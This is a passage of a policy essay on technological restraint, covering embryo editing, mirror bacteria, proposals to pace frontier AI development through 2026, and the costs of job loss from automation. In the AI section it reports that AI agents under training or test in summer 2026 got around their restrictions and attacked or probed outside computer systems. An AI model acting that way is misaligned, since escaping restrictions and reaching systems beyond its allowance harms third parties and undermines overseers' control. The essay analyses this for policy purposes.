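But the agreement was looser than it sounded. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies said that clinical trials might be acceptable one day for serious diseases under strict oversight. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child followed in 2019. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit. Several American scientists had known of He's plans,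 and some tried to talk him out of them, but none stopped him or made the plans public.

Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for implanting edited embryos. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. His sentence was far harsher than the best-known punishment from the recombinant DNA years. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission, and Walters reports that the NIH restricted his grants for three years.

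A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. Britain permits research on edited embryos under licence but not implantation. The United States has no outright ban, but since the end of 2015 Congress has put a clause in the FDA's annual budget that stops the agency from considering any application for a trial. Another budget clause bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Many states allow private funding for it, so the NIH has little of the influence over this research that it had over genetic research in 1976.

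Several companies have begun to use that freedom. In 2025, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which raised about $30 million, announced that they would study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. Bootstrap Bio is more open about its interest in enhancing children's traits. The companies have described their work as research that must come before any pregnancy, but a company could eventually take a finished method to a country with no law against it. In May 2025, two scientific societies and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium. The alliance's members mostly develop treatments for existing patients and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against all gene editing.

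In 2026, the law across most of the world still bans pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, and no such birth has been publicly confirmed since He Jiankui's third case. The restraint on developing the method is much weaker.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from the left-handed form of their components. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, but some scientists had started working towards a mirror bacterium, partly with public money, because it might teach them about the origin of life or produce long-lasting drugs.

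In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the natural predators of bacteria might not be able to control them. If so, an escape could be catastrophic and impossible to reverse. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence of safety, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules for medicines. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave it up.

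In February 2025 many participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar endorsed the same position. Philanthropists funded a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which helped to arrange conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The main disagreement has been over where research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. In 2026 restraint still depends on recommendations and funding decisions, and no treaty requires it.

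This is an unusually good time for a moratorium on mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, so no company depends on one and few careers do. The harms are also easier to foresee than the Collingridge dilemma would suggest, because the main danger follows from basic chemistry and biologists could describe it before anyone had built a mirror bacterium.

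### Why restraint held or slipped

A moratorium is harder to maintain when more people are capable of breaking it. Suppose each laboratory has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking an agreement in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% a year with ten laboratories and 86% with 2,000. Recombinant DNA research in 1974 was closer to the ten-laboratory case, as mirror-life research is today. Human embryo editing is closer to the other, because CRISPR is cheap and fertility clinics are widespread. He Jiankui needed only a small team to produce the first gene-edited babies.

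Walters attributes much of the compliance with the 1976 guidelines to federal funding, which supported most recombinant DNA research. A scientist who broke the rules could lose a career's worth of grants. The government's leverage has weakened as industry's share of research funding has grown. By his figures, American industry spent a little less than the federal government on health research in 1986 ($6.2 billion against $6.8 billion) but 39% more in 1995 ($18.6 billion against $13.4 billion).

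Professional disapproval works best when it has consequences. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa concludes from case studies that norms are particularly strong when enforceable regulation supports them. He uses geoengineering to illustrate how fragile they are without it. Climate scientists long treated research into methods such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. He Jiankui's case shows that colleagues also need somewhere to report a violation and a clear duty to do so.

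Restraint is also easier when people can get most of what they want another way. If both parents carry one copy of a faulty gene that causes disease only when a child inherits two copies, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. If a couple has five embryos, the chance that all five are affected is about one in a thousand. Screening embryos lets nearly all such couples have a healthy child without editing. It does much less for parents who want a trait that neither of them can pass on, so editing for enhancement may be harder to restrain than editing to prevent disease.

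### Whether these cases are typical

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He argues that we underestimate how common restraint is because cancelled weapons are less well remembered than those that were built, and people who do notice a cancelled project tend to assume it would never have worked.

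Maas is probably right about that bias, but his list errs in the opposite direction by including some cases that were not restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it. Nuclear aircraft were dangerous, but they were also very expensive, and missiles could do the job. The enormous bomb had no obvious target. Maas acknowledges that motives are difficult to separate and that some people stopped because they thought a technology unworkable or redundant. Secrecy also hides failures of restraint, which makes some agreements look more effective than they were.

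AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, under which somebody must have expected to capture substantial value and given it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Of the genetics cases, only embryo editing, where the child bears most of the risk, fits it well. Laboratory workers would have been the first victims of a dangerous recombinant bacterium, and a mirror bacterium might kill its makers along with everyone else. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible but uninvestigated case.

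The project found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature for restraint. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but not how often it happens. The project could have found twenty examples whether people resist half of all tempting technologies or one in a hundred. Estimating the rate requires a sample chosen without regard to outcome. Nuclear weapons programmes come close to such a sample. Maas counts about 31 to 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered. Ten countries, including South Africa, went on to build a bomb, so roughly 70% stopped. But many of them stopped under an ally's protection or pressure, and a programme that a government had only considered was easy to give up.

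### The objection that little was at stake

A technological determinist can accept everything above and reply that none of these technologies offered anyone a large, quick advantage. A country that edited embryos would wait twenty years for the first of them to become adults, and there is no market for mirror bacteria. The 1974 pause lasted only seven months, until Asilomar, and the stricter rules that followed lasted only a few years.

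AI Impacts has looked for cases with more at stake. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century, for a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But Korzekwa concedes that it is unclear who could have captured these gains, and he considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A drug company that was already going to sell every dose it made had little to gain from a quicker trial. For geoengineering, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the benefit to a large country at tens of billions of dollars a year or more, enough to justify acting alone. Most of that benefit is still in the future, though, so the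 temptation has been weak so far.

Recombinant DNA research itself provides the better reply. By 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and the winner stood to gain a large market and fame. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a high-containment laboratory to work with the human gene, so it took the experiment to a British military site at Porton Down, where contamination ruined it. Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, instead built the gene from chemicals, which the strict rules for human genes did not cover. It won the race with its partners. Gilbert's team had followed the rules even though they slowed it down in a race it badly wanted to win. Compliance was not perfect. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco working on rat insulin used a carrier for the gene before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and started again.

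So restraint can survive commercial rivalry, at least when it restricts how people do the work but still lets them finish it. Military rivalry is a harder test. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), but it had no inspectors. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add its own prohibition on using recombinant DNA for weapons because, as Johnson reports, it thought the treaty's prohibition was broad enough. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, and its scientists were using recombinant DNA techniques in it.

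Maas thinks a technology was more likely to be restrained when it took a long time to develop and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or absent for AI. The scientists and executives who called for a pause in AI training in 2023 were asking companies to stop improving a product that already had millions of customers.

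Korzekwa adds a difficulty that would remain even if AI developers behaved as well as the geneticists did. With most technologies, the harm grows with the number of violations, so two badly run nuclear plants are about twice as bad as one. When one scientist broke the agreement on embryos, the direct risk fell on three children. But a single violation involving a mirror bacterium, or possibly a sufficiently powerful AI system, could put everyone at risk.

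## Attempts to set the pace of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no laboratory announced a pause in response. Within a year Google and Anthropic had released models about as capable as GPT-4, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had founded his own AI company.

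By late 2026 the heads of some of these laboratories were themselves calling for a slowdown. Most want pacing, or slowing the improvement of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) without halting it, so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

### From a pause letter to a speed limit

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The employees wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the debate that followed, in which people disagreed about when a slowdown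 would be prudent and whether to prepare for one at all.

That summer, AI agents in training or under test at several companies got around their restrictions and attacked or probed outside computer systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Axios (August 2026) put the pause at two weeks. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and Reuters (September 2026) reported that it had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

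In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for a longer slowdown. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the ones that summer could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that the United States seek an understanding with China.

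Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. This is probably right for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). But lawmakers could have written laws, and engineers could have developed ways to audit data centres, without more capable models. The lack of such laws and audit methods is a large part of the difficulty in 2026.

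On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures slows development by itself.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Every frontier company would admit evaluators. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, and they would have to improve their safeguards before their models passed set levels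 of capability. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

### What each mechanism would slow

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes several pacing policies: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. He also separates pacing from safety regulation in general. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules but still want slower progress to give people who defend computer networks, for example, more time to prepare.

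Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They do not slow AI development themselves, but most other pacing rules depend on facts that only insiders can see, such as when a training run began or which model a researcher used. Mowshowitz, on his site thezvi, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' usefulness also depends heavily on whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

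Limits on computing power would slow development directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, with the user, time, model, and code or data involved. Each company would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, work on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The chips would still earn money, so this shift should cost the company less than switching them off.

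In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves AI extremely quickly. But because the cap limits only the share of computing used for capabilities work, it would allow more of that work as a company bought more chips. If a company cut that share from 66% to 15% and its total computing doubled every year, its capabilities work would return to the original amount of computing in a little over two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

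Leicht thinks companies could easily game such limits. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat the basic version, for example by using undeclared chips or describing capabilities research as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that would not require auditors to decide what counts as safety research. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish all the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions. Companies would be reluctant to count work that makes models more capable as safety research, because publishing it would give their discoveries to rivals. The drawback is that some safety research is dangerous to publish.

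Delaying a release mostly slows diffusion. It gives software companies time to fix flaws that a new model could exploit, and it leaves rivals with less to copy. Anyone can check the release date, but a long delay could make matters worse if the company uses the model internally to build its successor.

OpenAI prefers to tie progress to thresholds of capability. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is more objective than asking experts whether a model seems dangerous. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements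 from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company has not said where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has adopted a small version of Amodei's speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research intended to make later models more capable. It can still use older models for such research, and the new one for alignment, security and safety work. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei has called the rule an experiment and said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put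 ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the two-week wait would set each model back by at most 15 × 14/365, or just under 0.6 points, and by that much only if all progress stopped during the wait. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months apart, differ by about 17 points.

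The actual delay to Anthropic's research depends on how much the new model would have sped it up. If the new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, the work they do during the 14-day wait would have taken 14/*s* days with it, so the delay is 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The delay is little more than a day if the new model makes research 10% faster, a week if it doubles the speed, and nearly 13 days if it multiplies the speed by ten.

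This is a sensible property for a speed limit, because the wait slows research only a little while AI is a modest help to researchers, and slows it more as AI takes over the work. The wait also limits how quickly fully automated research could produce new models. If every model had to wait 14 days before working on its successor, there could be at most 26 generations in a year. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most six generations a year at 60 days and four at 90.

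Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have tried to model the effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

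The Swedish mathematician Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. This is an upper limit, because he deliberately assumes that nothing else advances during the waits, and he still considers it hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

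Häggström is right that so little time is not enough to solve a hard research problem. The better argument for the wait is that it tests a rule whose waiting period a company or government could later lengthen. Lifland also sees some value in the practice.

A useful test would need somebody to check it. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which model each researcher used, and an evaluator could inspect a random sample from the 14 days. Experiments that improve both safety and capabilities would be hard to classify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. Anthropic might also release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them advances the frontier enough to count.

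### Why Amodei does not stop

Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits from it, especially in medicine, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time to advance alignment.

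The first of these reasons would disappear if every country stopped together, but the other two would not. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he would not. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how Amodei would find out in time if it couldn't. Amodei could partly answer this by naming the evidence that would make him stop. Without that, the promise to stop is hard to rely on, because people building a dangerous system are under pressure to interpret ambiguous results favourably.

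Lifland, by contrast, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Under his plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei's plan looks reasonable if a year or two is enough but inadequate if ten years are needed, and nobody has a good way of estimating how long it will take.

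A narrower dispute is whether Anthropic should stop alone. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports a strategy its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which the blogger Scott Alexander has opposed. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stopped, it would probably delay the frontier by a few months at most. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mainly on how much it would alarm governments. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed its main business for safety reasons, that would be hard to ignore, but the company could not use the same tactic again.

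### Whether a slowdown gives China the lead

The claim that China would overtake a slower United States assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, cited Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and concluded that they would trail by 13 or 14 months if their developers did not follow American work.

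The second figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They also benefit from published research, stolen secrets, and training data that gets cheaper within months.

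If this is right, the effect of a slowdown depends on its form. Suppose copying American models saves China six months, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. The models Chinese companies can copy would then be six months older, so the gap between the two countries' best models, released or not, may hardly change. The gap between the models on sale would probably shrink for a while, so American companies would lose some sales.

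A limit on research computing would reduce the lead more. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of computing accounts for a little over three months of the lead. Cutting capabilities work from 66% to 15% of American computing would reduce the advantage to between three and four times, or a lead of about six months. If Chinese laboratories still recovered half of that, the lead would be about three months. This calculation is crude, but it agrees with ChinaTalk's view that such limits would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

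Both estimates of the gap have weaknesses. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lead to account for this, though the headline figure leaves them out. An average also hides differences between skills. China appears to be closest in agentic coding, where AI writes and tests software by itself, and this is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

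The 13- or 14-month figure depends on scarce evidence about distillation and on the assumption that Chinese laboratories don't use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk argues that they probably don't, because companies with more chips can run more experiments. A slowdown of several years would also give China time to make more of its own chips, so the sixteenfold advantage might not last.

Distillation is also getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find workarounds. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind and the United States will have more room to slow down. But slowing American development would then do less to slow China, because Chinese laboratories would already rely more on their own work.

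The evidence suggests that a slowdown of several months would be fairly safe for the American lead. It gives much less support for a slowdown of one or two years, which Amodei wants, unless China slows too, and almost none for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. Lifland therefore wants an international agreement, whereas Amodei's five principles are for American law.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

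The Trump administration does not want to slow AI down. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported, a few days after saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But in June, within days of Fable 5's launch, his government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the model, citing national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same things and that it had seen almost none of the evidence. By November it had released Fable 5.2. The episode suggests that the government already has considerable power over releases but no settled procedure for using it.

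After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, September 2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, September 2026). The channel might stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not limit what either country may build.

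China has reason to be wary of a joint slowdown, since it would be agreeing to remain in second place. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to American plans for atomic energy in 1946. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, but these aims partly conflict. Access to chips is one of the most valuable things the United States could offer China in return for restraint, but giving China more chips would reduce the lead that makes it safer for American companies to slow down.

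Members of Congress are more willing to regulate than the president is. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on risk oversight, independent evaluation and reporting. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the bill took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduction, which is very fast for Congress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

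### Why companies do not slow down alone

A company that favours slowing down can still lose by doing it first. Dafoe thinks the same kind of rivalry makes countries adopt technologies. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Amodei published his second essay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

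The obvious solution is for the companies to agree on a pace. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to hold back better models could look like such an agreement.

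Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would make buildings unsafe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement on AI safety would have a better purpose than the carmakers' agreement, but lawyers would still be nervous about it. Each company may decide on its own to slow down, and Congress can order all of them to slow down or exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support because of the antitrust risk.

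Some companies' safety policies also take competitors into account. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, but in February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor (February 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to disclose the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

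Each clause is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves little if another releases the same capability. But together the clauses let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose three companies each test new models for 60 days, and one cuts this to 10. The other two can then cite that cut to justify shortening their own tests, even if both would have preferred 60 days.

Companies could also promise to slow down on the condition that their competitors do the same. If evaluators could confirm that the others had slowed down, no company would have to risk going first. Every serious competitor would still have to make the promise, and they would have to agree on what counts as slowing down. Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, but it contains no such promise.

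### What had changed by December 2026

| Measure | What companies or governments have done | What they have only promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic has admitted six researchers from METR, and OpenAI allows some form of access | Full employee-like access at every frontier company |
| Speed limit | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
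| Release | Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its defences against misuse | Government power to block a model under a fixed procedure |
| Training | OpenAI has paused twice, and Anthropic has postponed its next large run | Caps on computing for capabilities research |
| Thresholds | OpenAI has published its perplexity figures | Agreed limits that a company may not pass without better safeguards |
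| Government action | The United States has a voluntary accord with companies and an incident channel with China | A federal pacing law, or a joint slowdown with China |

Giving evaluators access to new models is probably the most useful change so far, because other rules can build on it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. That is a small team to evaluate a company whose AI systems do a growing share of its research.

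Anthropic's postponed training run is harder to assess. The company moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest, and says it will use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because the next model may arrive six weeks late but benefit from research done in the meantime. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued, so Anthropic should have better methods by the time it starts pretraining.

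Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. The company's 26 October prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, five weeks before the essay made it news. The delay itself is believable because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal penalties. But Anthropic alone will decide when it has done enough to resume, and it released Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 between the two essays.

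The transfer of staff may matter more than the six-week delay. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Because researchers take their experience with them, the transfers could slow capabilities work and speed up work in the other areas for longer than the delay would, although no law prevents Anthropic from moving them back.

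A federal law would be harder to reverse. The November elections gave Democrats a majority in the Congress that meets in January 2027, which may improve the chances of AI legislation, according to Punto Informatico. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

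## What slowing or cushioning automation can save

Suppose that 4% of the people in an occupation leave it each year, because they retire, change careers or die, and that automation will eventually eliminate every job in it. If employers stop hiring now and keep everyone else until a closing date 20 years away, about 56% of the present workers will have left by then without anyone dismissing them. With five years' notice, 18% will have left, and with two years' notice, 8%. (The formula is 1 − 0.96<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of years.)

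Employers rarely keep every job until the last day. If the jobs disappear evenly over the period, ordinary departures cover only about 42%, 12% and 6% of them, because fewer people remain to leave as the workforce shrinks. The calculation also assumes that nobody new joins, but people kept taking up hand-loom weaving long after the power loom arrived. On the other hand, annual turnover of 4% is low. At 10% a year, 88% of workers would leave within 20 years and 41% within five.

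Slowing automation therefore prevents some dismissals even if it changes nothing else. Its value also depends on how much each remaining dismissal harms the worker.

### What losing a job costs

The classic estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. Using official earnings records from Pennsylvania, they compared people who left during a mass layoff, after at least six years with the same employer, with similar people who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before the layoff, fell sharply when it came and then partly recovered. In the sixth year after the layoff, long after most had found new work, they were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise.

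*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, 2011) estimates how much the timing of a layoff affects workers' lost earnings. It uses Social Security records for men who had been in their jobs for at least three years, and adds up their losses over 20 years, giving later years less weight. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former pay, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8%.

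Both groups lost their seniority and whatever skills were useful only to their old employer. The second group, laid off in a slump, seems to have lost as much again because few firms were hiring. That additional loss was avoidable if a government could have kept unemployment down or persuaded employers to spread out the layoffs. The avoidable share may be somewhat less than half of the second group's total loss, since the people and firms affected by layoffs in a slump may differ from those affected in better times.

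For the imaginary occupation, these figures imply that a 20-year closure costs each original worker an average of 0.6 years of pay, because 44% of them lose 1.4 years each. A two-year closure costs 1.3 years if the rest of the economy is healthy. If so many other closures happen at the same time that workers face the equivalent of a slump, it costs 2.6 years, more than four times as much as the slow closure. The comparison with a slump is imperfect, because automation normally raises output while a recession lowers it, but displaced workers may find it just as hard to get a job in either case when so many others are looking for the same work.

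Job loss also seems to kill people. Sullivan and von Wachter found in 2009 that death rates among men who had held their jobs for years were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff. Giving laid-off workers money would probably prevent only some of these deaths.

### What compensation and retraining recover

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by trade, pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits while workers retrain. Simply comparing people who enrol with people who don't is misleading, because those who enrol may have worse prospects to begin with.

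Benjamin Hyman got around this in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). A Labor Department official had to approve each group of workers, and some officials were more lenient than others. Since the department assigned cases more or less at random, similar groups could get different answers by luck. Hyman linked the decisions to census records for about 300,000 workers. He estimated that approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000, partly because pay was higher and partly because more of them worked. The annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

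This is a large effect. A person whose annual pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 would lose $100,000 over ten years, and the programme would have made up half of that. An earlier official evaluation, published in 2012, found that participants earned less than similar people outside the programme. Hyman's result is more credible because his comparison depends on which official a case happened to go to, rather than on a researcher's judgement of who is similar. It applies only to borderline cases, where another official might have decided differently.

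The same programme offered wage insurance to people over 50. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the insurance paid half the difference for two years, usually up to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 to $37,000 would receive $4,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above the age limit with those just below it, who could get the programme's retraining but not the insurance. The eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the long run. The researchers estimated that the insurance paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Congress nevertheless let the programme's power to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

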